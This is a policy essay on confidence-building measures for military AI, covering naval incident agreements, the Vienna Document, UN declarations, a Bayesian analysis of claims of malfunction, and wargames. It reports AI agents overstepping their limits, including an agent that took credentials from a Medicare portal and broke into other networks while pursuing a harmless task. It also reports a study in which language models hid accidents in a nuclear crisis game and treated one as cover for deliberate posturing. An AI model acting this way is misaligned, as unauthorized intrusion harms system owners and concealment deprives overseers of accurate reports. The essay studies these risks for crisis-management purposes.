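- limits on military readiness and operations

Limits on operations come close to arms control, since an army that caps the size of its exercises has accepted a restriction. But the army keeps all its tanks, whereas under arms control a state gives up developing, fielding or using a weapon. By the standard of *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an arms control measure fails if it restrains nobody. A confidence-building measure can succeed without restraining anyone if it prevents a misunderstanding, although prevented misunderstandings are hard to count.

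Most CBMs don't need parliamentary approval, and governments can easily change them as technology changes. Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney made an early case for applying them to military AI in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Lawfare, a website on law and security, links the renewed interest in CBMs to the political difficulty of making treaties and bans. Some governments distrust this convenience. Puscas records that in UN talks on autonomous weapons, Pakistan argued that CBMs complement binding rules but do not replace them, while Britain said a treaty could not serve the same purpose as CBMs. A state that wants no limits on its weapons may well offer CBMs instead, but they can still prevent accidents while states argue about a treaty.

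### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely and sometimes collided. In May 1967 Soviet destroyers scraped the American destroyer USS *Walker* on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. In 1972, at a summit in Moscow, the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. John Warner, then secretary of the navy, signed for the United States, and later, as a senator, he helped propose the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers.

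The agreement allowed both navies to go on shadowing each other but set rules for doing it:

- Ships obey the international collision regulations, and a ship that is watching another stays far enough away to avoid a collision.
- Crews do not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges.
- Ships signal their manoeuvres, and warn when submarines are exercising nearby.
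- Pilots do not stage mock attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them.
- Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of activities that endanger ships or aircraft.
- The navies tell each other about collisions through their naval attachés, and meet every year to review the agreement.

The Soviet negotiators wanted fixed minimum distances, but the Americans did not. The agreement referred the question to a committee, which never settled on any numbers, so captains had to judge a safe distance themselves.

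Naval officers led the annual reviews. They went through each side's complaints privately, often with photographs, and could talk as professionals about seamanship rather than Cold War rivalry. The reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when much other contact between the two governments stopped.

By American counts, there were more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 a year in the early 1980s. It is hard to say how much of this fall the agreement caused. Relations were improving anyway, and crews may have become more careful with practice. Each navy also decided for itself what to count. But the agreement probably helped, because the numbers stayed down after relations soured again, even though the Soviet navy was by then sailing more widely and meeting American ships more often.

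The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement did not stop deliberate collisions. In February 1988, Soviet ships bumped two American warships, the *Yorktown* and the *Caron*, in the Black Sea. The agreement covered only the high seas, and the American ships were in Soviet territorial waters, where the United States claimed a right of passage that the Soviet Union denied.

### Rules between the United States and China

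The United States has signed more agreements of this kind with China than it did with the Soviet Union, but they have had less effect. The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998 set up regular meetings between the American and Chinese armed forces but had no detailed rules for encounters. In April 2014 both navies and others from around the western Pacific adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which provides signals and standard radio phrases for warships that meet by chance. That November, alongside their agreement to announce major military activities, the two governments signed voluntary rules for safe behaviour when their ships meet. They added rules for aircraft in 2015.

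Chinese warships have repeatedly risked collisions with American ones since then, according to CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024). In September 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the USS *Decatur* in the South China Sea. The Pentagon said it had counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous ten years. China blames American patrols for these encounters.

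The 1972 agreement rested on both navies' interest in continuing to sail all over the world. China, by contrast, regards many of the places where its forces meet American ones as its own sea or airspace, so a rule that makes such meetings safer also makes American patrols easier. Chinese leaders object to hotlines for the same reason. China has also been willing to cancel the consultations when displeased, as it did in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. They resumed only in 2024.

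### A version for uncrewed craft

The officers who wrote these rules assumed that every ship had a captain. Horowitz and Scharre suggested an "international autonomous incidents agreement", mainly for the air and sea. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) quotes them as saying that it would reduce accidental escalation by autonomous systems and doubt about whether anyone had intended a system's actions. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* also proposes such an agreement.

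Horowitz and Scharre worried mainly that machines follow their programming even when it no longer makes sense. In 2021 no machine could carry out an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", as a human officer can. Today's language models can interpret such an order, but a drone boat may run much simpler software, and there is little evidence of how any model would apply the order in a real standoff. An uncrewed craft that has lost its radio link also can't receive a command to stop. Horowitz and Scharre compare this to the Battle of New Orleans, which American and British troops fought after the peace treaty because the news had not reached them.

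Mistakes at sea could escalate quickly. CNAS points out that in modern naval warfare the side that first attacks effectively is likely to win, so a captain who thinks a malfunctioning drone is the start of an attack has a strong reason to fire.

The idea received little attention until the charity adviser Founders Pledge gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether such an agreement was feasible. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* quotes a participant in a workshop that followed, who believed that people had spent more hours on CBMs for autonomous systems that day than in all the time before. The table compares provisions from CNAS's 2024 report with the nearest existing rules.

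| Proposed provision | Nearest existing rule | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the US–China rules to uncrewed craft | The 2014 rules for ships | The law of the sea defines a warship partly by its officer and crew |
| Standard signals and communications, perhaps showing whether software is in control | Ships' flags, lights and radio phrases | Nobody dies if a rival rams or seizes a craft with no crew, which makes it a tempting target |
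| A way to indicate loss of control | A ship that cannot manoeuvre shows two red lights | A government could claim loss of control to excuse an attack |
| Zones closed to armed uncrewed craft | Warnings that keep ships away from firing exercises | The two countries disagree about whose waters these are |
| No nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft | None for ships; this is arms control | Outsiders cannot easily see what a craft carries |

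The loss-of-control signal is the measure that would most help the destroyer captain with a dozen stray drones approaching. If each drone switched on an agreed light and radio code when its link failed, the captain would know about the failure within seconds, before any duty officer ashore could send a message. The signal would have to run on separate equipment, or the fault that disabled the drone might disable the signal too. American air traffic controllers already use a special transponder code for drones that have lost their link.

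A government could abuse the signal by turning on an armed drone's fault light and sending the drone towards a ship. The captain would still be free to shoot the drone down, though, and after one such deception other navies would ignore that government's genuine signals.

A new agreement that covers drones would need to specify the distances that the negotiators of 1972 left to their captains. An experienced officer can follow the instruction to stay "far enough away to avoid a collision", but an engineer who programs a drone usually has to turn it into a number of metres that varies with speed and weather. If two navies' drones use different numbers, each navy may think the other is behaving aggressively.

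If a navy programs a thousand drones to keep 500 metres away from another navy's vessels, all of them will try to, whereas an angry or bored human crew might not. The other navy can check the drones' behaviour by watching them. But a software update can change the whole fleet's behaviour overnight, so a good record last year is weaker evidence about a drone than about a captain.

Such an agreement would cover vessels and aircraft that a lookout or radar operator can see, so it would not help engineers who find an AI agent in their power grid. A similar rule for software might require companies' agents to carry a digital signature identifying the operator and a contact who answers at all hours. Developers could adopt this without waiting for governments. Spies and thieves would leave the signature off, so its absence would prove little, but engineers who found a valid one would know whom to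 call.

### The Vienna Document

Rules for encounters concern forces that are already close to each other. Europe's main system of voluntary openness tries to make armies predictable long before that. The members of the OSCE, which include Russia and the United States, adopted the Vienna Document in 1990 and last revised it in 2011. Under the current version:

- Each state tells the others every year how its forces are organised and what major weapons they have.
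- It gives at least 42 days' notice of exercises involving 9,000 or more troops or 250 or more tanks, and invites observers if at least 13,000 troops take part.
- It accepts up to three inspections a year.
- It answers within 48 hours if another state asks about unusual military activity.

The document also limits how often a state may hold exercises with more than 40,000 troops or 900 tanks. Puscas uses these limits as an example of a CBM that restrains behaviour.

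Governments have found ways around the thresholds. Russia declared that 12,700 troops would take part in its 2017 *Zapad* exercise with Belarus, just below the level that requires observers, but Western governments thought the true number was much higher. In February 2022 Ukraine used the 48-hour procedure to ask about the Russian forces gathering near its border. Russia did not explain them, and invaded on 24 February. The procedure could not stop an invasion that Russia had decided on, but the refusal was a useful warning because Russia had promised to answer such requests.

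An AI version could copy much of this. States could exchange annual statements of which kinds of military decisions they allow software to make, who must approve them, and how they test the systems. They could also announce exercises in which more than, for example, a hundred uncrewed craft operate together. A threshold based on the number of craft works better than one based on the use of AI, because observers can count drones but cannot see whether AI controls them. The Vienna Document also provides for demonstrations of new types of major weapons, and a navy could show foreign officers how it halts a drone swarm. The 48-hour procedure would suit questions about an odd pattern of drone flights, but it is much too slow for an intrusion in progress. Inspections are the hardest part to copy, because inspectors cannot count copies of a model the way they count tanks in a depot.

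Declarations can also be incomplete, inaccurate or out of date. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention file annual forms on their laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants. UNIDIR's experts told Puscas that the returns have been scant and inconsistent, mainly because some states lack the will to file them and partly because they lack staff. Some governments report no major change despite rapid growth in their biotechnology industries, and others make honest mistakes because their agencies have not coordinated. A form that contradicts public information can leave other states more suspicious than no form would. AI changes faster than biotechnology, so an annual declaration about particular models would be out of date within months, while a declaration about who may authorise which actions would stay accurate for longer.

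### What AI developers can disclose

In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop on confidence-building measures for the large general-purpose models that companies were beginning to sell. The participants included people from Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face. Shoker and colleagues describe the measures the participants proposed: crisis hotlines, incident sharing, system cards, marks that identify AI-generated content, tabletop exercises, sharing of datasets and evaluations, and joint red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

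In a system card, a developer describes what a model is for, where it fails and what testers found. The card can reveal a good deal about a model's abilities without helping anyone copy the model. For defence uses, the workshop wanted cards to cover how operators over-rely on a system, so that outsiders could better understand an accident. Leading developers now routinely publish system cards, but they usually do so when they release a model, so an experimental model like the one that entered the Medicare portal may never get a public card.

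Shoker and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders often cannot check a card, because they lack access to the version of the model it describes, and that a rival state would have reasons to exaggerate or understate what its model can do. They suggest supporting the cards with joint red teaming. On incident sharing, the participants could not settle what counts as an incident or why a company would report one.

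Companies can still be more open about safety than about performance. Work that makes a model safer is largely separate from work that makes it more capable, so a developer can publish its safety tests without revealing much that competitors want. This is probably the workshop's most useful observation for governments, which could exchange methods for testing whether an agent stays within its instructions while keeping the agent secret.

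The workshop left out cyber risks on the grounds that they deserved their own forum. That now looks like a mistake, because the incidents with AI agents in the summer of 2026 were mostly unauthorised entries into other people's computers. AI companies' ordinary safety documents and the older diplomacy about cyber conflict each cover only part of that problem.

### Declarations, summits and UN votes

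Governments have also made general promises about military AI. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised text that November. States that endorse it agree, among other things, to review new systems for legality, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train operators, test systems throughout their life cycles, and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The revision dropped the February text's call for human control over nuclear weapons. The declaration does not provide for inspections, reports or penalties.

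The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in 2023. Each summit has produced a non-binding document for states to endorse. The UN General Assembly has also voted on the subject. The table lists the states that supported each text and the most important ones that did not.

| Text | Supporters | Who stayed out or opposed |
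|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | About 60 states | China, Russia and India |
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60, including the United States and China | Israel; the hosts did not invite Russia |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60, including the United States | China |
| REAIM outcome document, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states present | The United States and China |
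| General Assembly resolution on military AI, December 2025 | 167 votes in favour | Against: Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States |

The figure for the Political Declaration comes from *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, and Reuters reported the figure for A Coruña. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report the vote in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute.

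The United States and China have endorsed the same summit text only once, in 2023. The two countries, which have the most advanced AI, have since moved away from the process. Within about two years, the United States went from leading a declaration to voting against a UN resolution on the same subject. It also supported a separate resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 but opposed it in 2025. Bruun and colleagues attribute that change partly to the new administration in Washington and partly to wider tensions.

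The resolution that Washington opposed asks for very little. It followed a June 2025 report by the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, who had invited states to submit their views. Guterres urged states to consider regional CBMs suited to the particular features of AI and to start an inclusive process devoted to military AI. The Assembly responded by scheduling three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, with the stated purpose of letting states share views on the report. The exchanges were open to all member states and to companies, academics and civil society groups. Bruun and colleagues see them as a step towards the process Guterres wanted, but observe that much of the international discussion is still about terms and concerns rather than practical measures.

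General promises have some use within governments because officials who want more testing can point to them. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a state that plainly acts against its own statement will damage both its credibility and the norm. The investigation of the Minab school strike is an obvious occasion for a state that endorsed the Political Declaration to show what its promises mean in practice.

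### What states told UNIDIR

Counting endorsements is a poor way to judge what governments think, because a government that refuses to endorse a text may still be willing to engage. Before the 2026 summit, UNIDIR helped run consultations for five regions, in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York. Afina reports in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* that many states that had not endorsed the 2024 Blueprint kept coming to the meetings.

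Several states in Latin America and the Caribbean, a region that has banned nuclear weapons, feared that mentioning such weapons in the Blueprint would legitimise them. They also wanted more emphasis on preventing risks, and some disliked the description of greater lethality as an "opportunity". Participants in Islamabad worried that AI would speed up a conventional conflict between nuclear-armed neighbours. African states were especially concerned about armed groups acquiring the technology.

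Other reasons for not endorsing the text were more mundane. Some governments saw it only at the summit, too late to obtain approval at home. Some had no national policy on military AI to check it against, or no ministry clearly in charge. The organisers sometimes sent separate invitations to rival ministries. Visas and the reliance on English also caused problems. Some participants thought the West led the process, and many preferred the UN. Sending drafts out earlier would be an easy way to gain some endorsements.

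Confidence-building measures were popular in all five regions. Participants discussed incident reporting like that used in shipping and cybersecurity, outside observers, and joint red teaming, and they wanted such measures to apply across geopolitical blocs. In an exercise about an AI system whose use had gone wrong, they proposed suspending the system, sending in investigators and informing neighbouring states, which together come close to a notification system.

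At an earlier UNIDIR workshop in May 2024, Puscas asked officials from a varied group of states to give each possible measure two scores from 1 to 4, one for how politically acceptable it was and one for how much good it would do.

| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Publish good practice in testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Track-two exchanges between experts | 3.5 | 3.2 |
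| Regular talks between armed forces about scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Joint principles for particular high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| New international body for AI safety exchanges | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| UN expert group on CBMs for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The officials most favoured the measures that would require the least of their own governments. A government can write a national strategy without conceding anything to a rival, but the rival learns only a little from it. Talks between armed forces are the most promising measure because they scored well on both criteria. Puscas cautions that the results illustrate the views of the states that took part and do not represent the whole UN membership. Many of the scores also differ only slightly.

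### Whether CBMs need trust first

Supporters say that CBMs build trust, but critics reply that states agree to them only when they already trust each other, which is when CBMs matter least. The dates give the critics some support, since the 1972 agreement, the Helsinki conference and the Vienna Document all come from periods when East-West relations were better. CNAS points out that negotiating can even reduce trust, because each side studies the other's proposals for hidden advantages. If one side later breaks the rules in a crisis, the other may feel entitled to retaliate more strongly than if there had been no rules.

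But the Soviet and American navies did not trust each other in 1983, and their officers were still meeting every year. Both sides wanted to avoid losing ships and sailors in an accident. India and China offer a harsher test. They had several agreements about their disputed border, including limits on the use of weapons there, but these did not prevent clashes in 2020 that killed at least 20 Indian soldiers and, by China's account, four Chinese soldiers. The troops fought mostly with fists and clubs, however, and according to both CNAS reports, the agreements probably kept the number of deaths down. Relations got worse afterwards, and some Indians now regard the agreements as nearly meaningless.

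CBMs therefore seem to depend less on trust than on a shared interest in avoiding accidents. They fail when one side wants a confrontation, as Russia did in 2022. The same happened on a smaller scale in March 2023, when a Russian fighter collided with an American drone over the Black Sea. The Russian pilots were deliberately interfering with the drone, and CNAS doubts that any CBM would have stopped them.

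By this standard, uncrewed ships and aircraft are a promising subject for the United States and China. Neither country gains much if a faulty drone starts a war, and CNAS notes that Chinese military doctrine stresses keeping control of a crisis. AI agents in computer networks are less promising. Horowitz and Scharre found in 2021 that the United States, China and Russia had no clearly shared interests in cyberspace. Their intelligence agencies still benefit from uncertainty about who is behind an intrusion. But the three governments share an interest in not being blamed for an agent that a company has lost control of. A CBM limited to civilian accidents would serve that interest and could start without any promise to stop spying.

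### States without advanced AI

Most countries will buy military AI from abroad or get it inside ordinary commercial software. In the UNIDIR consultations, their governments complained that the summit texts paid too little attention to the gap between them and the leading powers. The gap shows in who takes part. Bruun and colleagues report that 31 member states sent Guterres their views on military AI, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons a year earlier.

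The United States and China could start with a bilateral agreement on how their drones behave towards each other, since two governments can agree more easily than 190 and these two have the systems most likely to cause a serious incident. Such an agreement would work badly for incidents on other states' territory, such as a stray swarm coming down in Philippine waters or a runaway agent using rented servers in Brazil. Smaller states can also start incidents with equipment they have bought.

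A government that buys AI-enabled equipment may be unable to explain what that equipment did. If a neighbouring state calls to ask whether a drone's border crossing was intentional, the government may have to answer that only the manufacturer can find out. In UNIDIR's procurement exercise, many participants wanted full control over the maintenance of the AI systems they were buying, but most of them admitted that they lacked the staff for it. Afina also reports a fear that buyers from poorer countries would have no effective legal claim against a foreign supplier if a system failed.

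Sales contracts could do more to solve this than additional UN meetings. A buyer could require the supplier to disclose faults found after the sale, keep usable logs, and have an engineer on call at all hours during an incident. Exporting governments could make such terms a condition of approving the sale. The buyer's officials would then have accurate information to give when another country calls. More UN meetings would not be enough on their own. Small delegations already struggle to attend the existing ones, which may partly explain why a new expert group scored so badly in the 2024 survey.

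## Telling an accident from an attack

A government whose AI agent has broken into a foreign network by mistake will say that the agent malfunctioned, but a government that ordered the break-in will probably say the same if caught. Economists call such a statement cheap talk because the sender loses nothing by making it, the recipient cannot check it, and a guilty government has as much reason to make it as an innocent one. Every hotline, notification form and fault light has this problem, since each can carry a false claim of innocence as easily as a true one.

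Governments have sometimes accepted a claim of accident on thin evidence and rejected one with better evidence behind it. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at an American frigate, the USS *Stark*, in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. Iraq said its pilot had mistaken the ship for an Iranian one. The Reagan administration accepted this, although Iraq never let American investigators question the pilot. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Washington blamed outdated maps, paid compensation and dismissed a CIA officer, but many Chinese officials never believed the explanation. The two governments started from different suspicions, since the United States was leaning towards Iraq in the Iran-Iraq War, while China opposed the whole American air campaign.

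### A worked example

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, can show how much a claim of malfunction should change a government's mind. Suppose a government finds a foreign AI agent in its network and thinks there is a 20% chance that another state sent it in deliberately. Suppose also that guilty states claim a malfunction 70% of the time, and that innocent states do so 90% of the time. (The other innocent states stay silent because they have not found out yet, or because their lawyers object.) The chance that the intrusion was deliberate, given the message, is then:

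(0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.14 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 16%

It is easier to see why by imagining 1,000 such intrusions, of which 200 are deliberate and 800 accidental.

| What the victim receives | Deliberate cases | Accidental cases | Chance that it was deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| A message claiming a malfunction | 140 | 720 | 16% |
| Silence, when a message was expected | 60 | 80 | 43% |
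| A message with evidence that is hard to fake | 20 | 720 | 3% |

The last row assumes that innocent states attach the evidence to every message, and that a guilty state could produce it only 10% of the time. Guilty and innocent states send the bare message almost equally often, so it hardly reduces suspicion. The evidence greatly reduces suspicion because an innocent state is nine times as likely as a guilty one to supply it.

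### What this means for a channel

A notification form should have space for evidence that is hard to fake, such as records made before the incident. *Machine Failing* (2024) describes a software fault in the American Patriot air-defence system during the 1991 Gulf War. After running for a long time without a restart, the system tracked incoming missiles less precisely, and one got through and killed 28 American soldiers. Technical specialists already knew about the fault and had written a fix, but nobody had hurried to install it. If a fault like this had harmed a neighbouring country instead, the old bug reports would have been good evidence of a real malfunction, since a state faking an accident would have had to prepare them in advance.

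An early warning is also evidence of an accident, because a spy who has not been caught has little reason to alert the victim. If a victim initially sees a 20% chance that an intrusion was deliberate, and innocent states warn victims before they notice anything in half of all cases while guilty states do so in only 5%, an early warning lowers that chance to about 2%. OpenAI's email to Services Australia was late and partly wrong, but it arrived before anyone at the agency knew about the break-in. That made it better evidence of good faith than a complete and accurate explanation sent after the agency had found the intruder.

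Silence is strong evidence of guilt in the example only because most innocent states speak up. It is much weaker evidence between governments that have no channel and no habit of using one. If Beijing, which has often left calls unanswered, stayed silent in 60% of innocent cases and 70% of guilty ones, its silence would raise the probability of guilt only from 20% to 23%. Even a government that usually speaks up may not know yet that anything has happened. A victim should therefore ask first, and become more suspicious only if it gets no answer.

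Expecting evidence can hurt honest states that cannot supply it. Suppose innocent states can attach evidence to only half of their messages, because the logs are secret or still on a company's servers. A message with evidence would then lower suspicion to about 5%, but a message without it would raise suspicion to 25%, higher than if no message had been expected and none had been sent. To protect honest senders, the form could let them say what evidence will follow and when. A sender that repeatedly missed its own deadlines would lose this protection.

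### What the invented numbers cannot show

Nobody has counted how often guilty and innocent states claim a malfunction, so those rates are guesses. The starting figure of 20% is also a guess, and the results depend heavily on it. In a naval standoff, a government might begin by thinking that an intrusion is 60% likely to be deliberate. The message without evidence would lower that to 54%, and the message with evidence would lower it to 14%. Evidence that would settle the matter in a quiet month would therefore still leave substantial doubt in a crisis, when the channel matters most.

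The other percentages would not stay fixed either. If the excuse worked well, more guilty states would use it. Once they used it as often as innocent states did, the recipient could not use it to tell the two apart.

How ministers should respond depends on the potential harm as well as the probability of an attack. A 3% chance that an agent in a nuclear command network is starting an attack may justify putting forces on alert, while a 43% chance that an intrusion into a statistics website was deliberate may justify only a sharp letter.

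The example also leaves out events that are partly deliberate and partly accidental. When a Chinese balloon crossed the continental United States in 2023, China expressed regret and said it was a civilian weather airship that wind had blown off course. The United States said it was a surveillance balloon. American officials later told reporters that it may have been heading for Guam before the weather diverted it. If so, China sent it to spy but did not mean it to cross the continental United States. Similarly, if an army ordered an AI agent to map one network and then found it in another, the army could truthfully call the second intrusion an accident.

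### Reading intent from what an agent does

Attribution means working out who caused an event and whether they intended it. After a computer intrusion, investigators usually infer intent from behaviour. An intruder who steals passwords, bypasses security controls and tries another route when one is blocked appears to be acting deliberately, while faulty software tends to crash or repeat the same action.

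AI agents make these clues much less reliable. The agent that took credentials from the Medicare portal was only looking for figures on skin medicines. An agent with a harmless task can use an intruder's methods because they help it finish the task. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a collection of essays from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn that governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from unintended escalation or a deliberate attack, and may increasingly see hostile intent in system failures.

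The best evidence of what people intended is the instructions they gave the agent, which its operator holds. The victim's logs show only what the agent did. Even genuine instructions can mislead investigators. An intelligence service could give an agent an innocent-looking research task about a foreign port, remove most of its safeguards and expect it to break in. If caught, the service could hand over the real instructions, which would seem to support a claim that the break-in was an accident. Investigators would also need to know which safeguards the operator had switched off, and whether it had seen the same agent break into systems before.

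### What people do in wargames

The right response to an incident can depend entirely on whether it was an accident or an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times with a total of 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former American officials and the rest were analysts. The participants played the president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They learned only in the second half, set a week later, that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible.

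The players wanted to respond differently to a Chinese attack and a rogue agent, and found that they could not combine the two responses. If China had attacked, they wanted to treat it as an act of war and prepare to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue agent was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading. If they wrongly blamed China, they could end up threatening the country whose cooperation they most needed. They asked for a way to tell an accident from an intentional attack, and for a back channel to Beijing set up in advance.

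The players also looked for steps that would be right whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Ministers can usefully take such steps while they wait for evidence. But uncertainty about further attacks pushed the players towards more aggressive options. This suggests that an early message should focus on whether the agent has stopped and how the victim can check, since the victim can test that within minutes but may wait weeks for proof of the cause. However, nobody played China in Smith and colleagues' exercise, so it shows that American advisers would want a channel, but not whether one would have helped.

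The type of loss also affects how much time states have for explanations. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. To test whether the crew made the difference, Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response to the loss of an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams read that a fictional country had shot down an unarmed Predator drone. The other three read the same scenario, except that the aircraft had carried four people, who all died.

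None of the four drone teams recommended military strikes, while all three crewed-aircraft teams did. If three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes regardless of which scenario they read, the chance of all three being in the crewed group would have been one in 35. The discussions also differed in tone. Members of the drone teams joked about the loss, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." In a follow-up survey of 158 American military officers, respondents also preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.

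In both the games and the survey, the act was openly hostile and the other country sent no message, so Lin-Greenberg measured how far people escalated, not whether they would believe an excuse. Still, the results suggest that a government that has lost only machines or data can wait for evidence before it responds. They give much less reason to think it could wait if a stray drone had killed sailors.

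In a wargame described in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), players changed how much autonomy they gave their weapons in order to show resolve. A navy that has just put its drones on full autonomy to look determined could struggle to convince an adversary that a later attack by them was an accident. The speed of the autonomous systems also led to inadvertent escalation in the game, which supports the worry that machines may act before leaders can use a hotline. The researchers expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, particularly those meant to de-escalate. These findings come from an exploratory study of one game, so they give little evidence of how often such problems would occur.

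AI may matter less to the players than these results imply. *Algorithmic Stability* reports on crisis games that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, held in early 2023. The organisers randomly varied a rival power's use of AI and saw no effect on the strategies players chose. Players kept mixing diplomacy, economic pressure and other familiar tools. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes later exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which put 15 to 20 senior officials at a time in the role of a cabinet facing an AI crisis.

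### Whom the public blames

A leader who privately believes a rival's explanation may still have to defend that belief to voters. Survey experiments, in which researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of a story, have begun to examine how people judge machine accidents. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three such experiments on representative samples of Americans. They varied how much a weapon did by itself and asked, among other things, how much people blamed a drone's operators when a mistake killed civilians. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham ran three studies with 628 participants on how people divide blame when a human and a machine act independently and both contribute to the harm.

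*Algorithmic Aversion?*, a survey experiment with a large American sample, found that people's opinions of autonomous weapons depend significantly on how error-prone they believe the weapons are. People who think AI weapons fail often may be more willing to believe a government that blames an attack on a malfunction, but they may also be angrier that it used such weapons at all.

All this research concerns weapons and blame in general. The narrower question in a crisis is whether people will believe a rival government that blames its software for harm to their country. A survey could test this cheaply by telling every respondent about the same intrusion and varying only the explanation, its timing and the accompanying evidence. Researchers would need to survey both Chinese and American respondents, since the *Stark* and Belgrade cases suggest that prior suspicion matters more than the wording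 of the explanation.

### Simulations with language models

Researchers can simulate crises with language models far more often than they can assemble officials for an exercise. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts and were easily swayed by how the scenario was framed. Both studies used models that companies have long since replaced.

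Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) came closer to testing the problem of accidents. Three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose what they would actually do, so they could bluff.

Once a side's actions reached the nuclear level, which began with public threats, the game had a 5% to 15% chance each turn of replacing its choice with a more extreme one. Only that side knew this was an accident, because its rival saw just the resulting action. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, across 18 of the 21 games. Two of them replaced already extreme choices by GPT-5.2 with all-out nuclear war.

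The game prompted the models to consider explaining accidents in their public statements, but none told its rival that an accident had been unintended. The rivals treated the accidents as deliberate. Some models also looked for an advantage in their own accidents. One wrote that its accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing", and another hoped that its rival would now think it reckless.

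Payne describes the rivals' reaction as a fundamental attribution error, the human tendency to explain others' actions by their character and overlook their circumstances. That seems too harsh. When Claude's actions reached the upper levels of escalation, they went further than it had announced in at least 60% of cases, and accidents can explain no more than a quarter of those. A rival that took such a jump for deliberate deception would usually have been right. The rival models were in a similar position to a government that hears a claim of malfunction from a habitual liar, but they received no such claim.

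The rules also gave the models little reason to confess. They won by gaining territory at the other side's expense, and the scoring did not reward them for avoiding war, which real governments have many reasons to do. The results come from only 21 games between fictional countries, so they are a poor guide to what human leaders would do, but they are a reason not to let a model draft crisis messages unsupervised. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) has since broadened testing to cover proliferation and arms control as well as escalation.

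| Study | Players | Could the two sides communicate? | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2020 | People | Through how much autonomy they gave their weapons | Deterrence and escalation |
| Lin-Greenberg | 28 people with military experience | No | Strength of the response |
| CSIS | People | The games varied a rival's AI, not communication | Choice of strategy |
| Smith and colleagues | 50 officials and analysts | No | What American advisers would want |
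| Payne | Three language models | Yes, through public announcements | Escalation, bluffing and disclosure of accidents |

The percentages in the worked example are invented, and none of these studies provides real ones. An experiment could estimate them with two teams of officials in separate rooms. One team would learn that its agent had entered the other's network, sometimes on its orders and sometimes by accident, and would decide what to say. The other team would estimate the probability that the intrusion was an attack, before and after reading the message. The organisers would let only some teams attach server logs. American and Chinese experts could run this as a track-two exercise without revealing anything about real systems.

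### The accident excuse as cover

The opposite danger is that governments will too readily believe a claim that an incident was an accident. A state could send an AI agent to map a rival's power grid, blame a malfunction if the rival noticed, apologise, stop the agent and keep the map. It could also fly a drone over a naval base and claim that it had drifted off course. The more reliably such excuses prevent retaliation, the less a state risks by probing its rivals.

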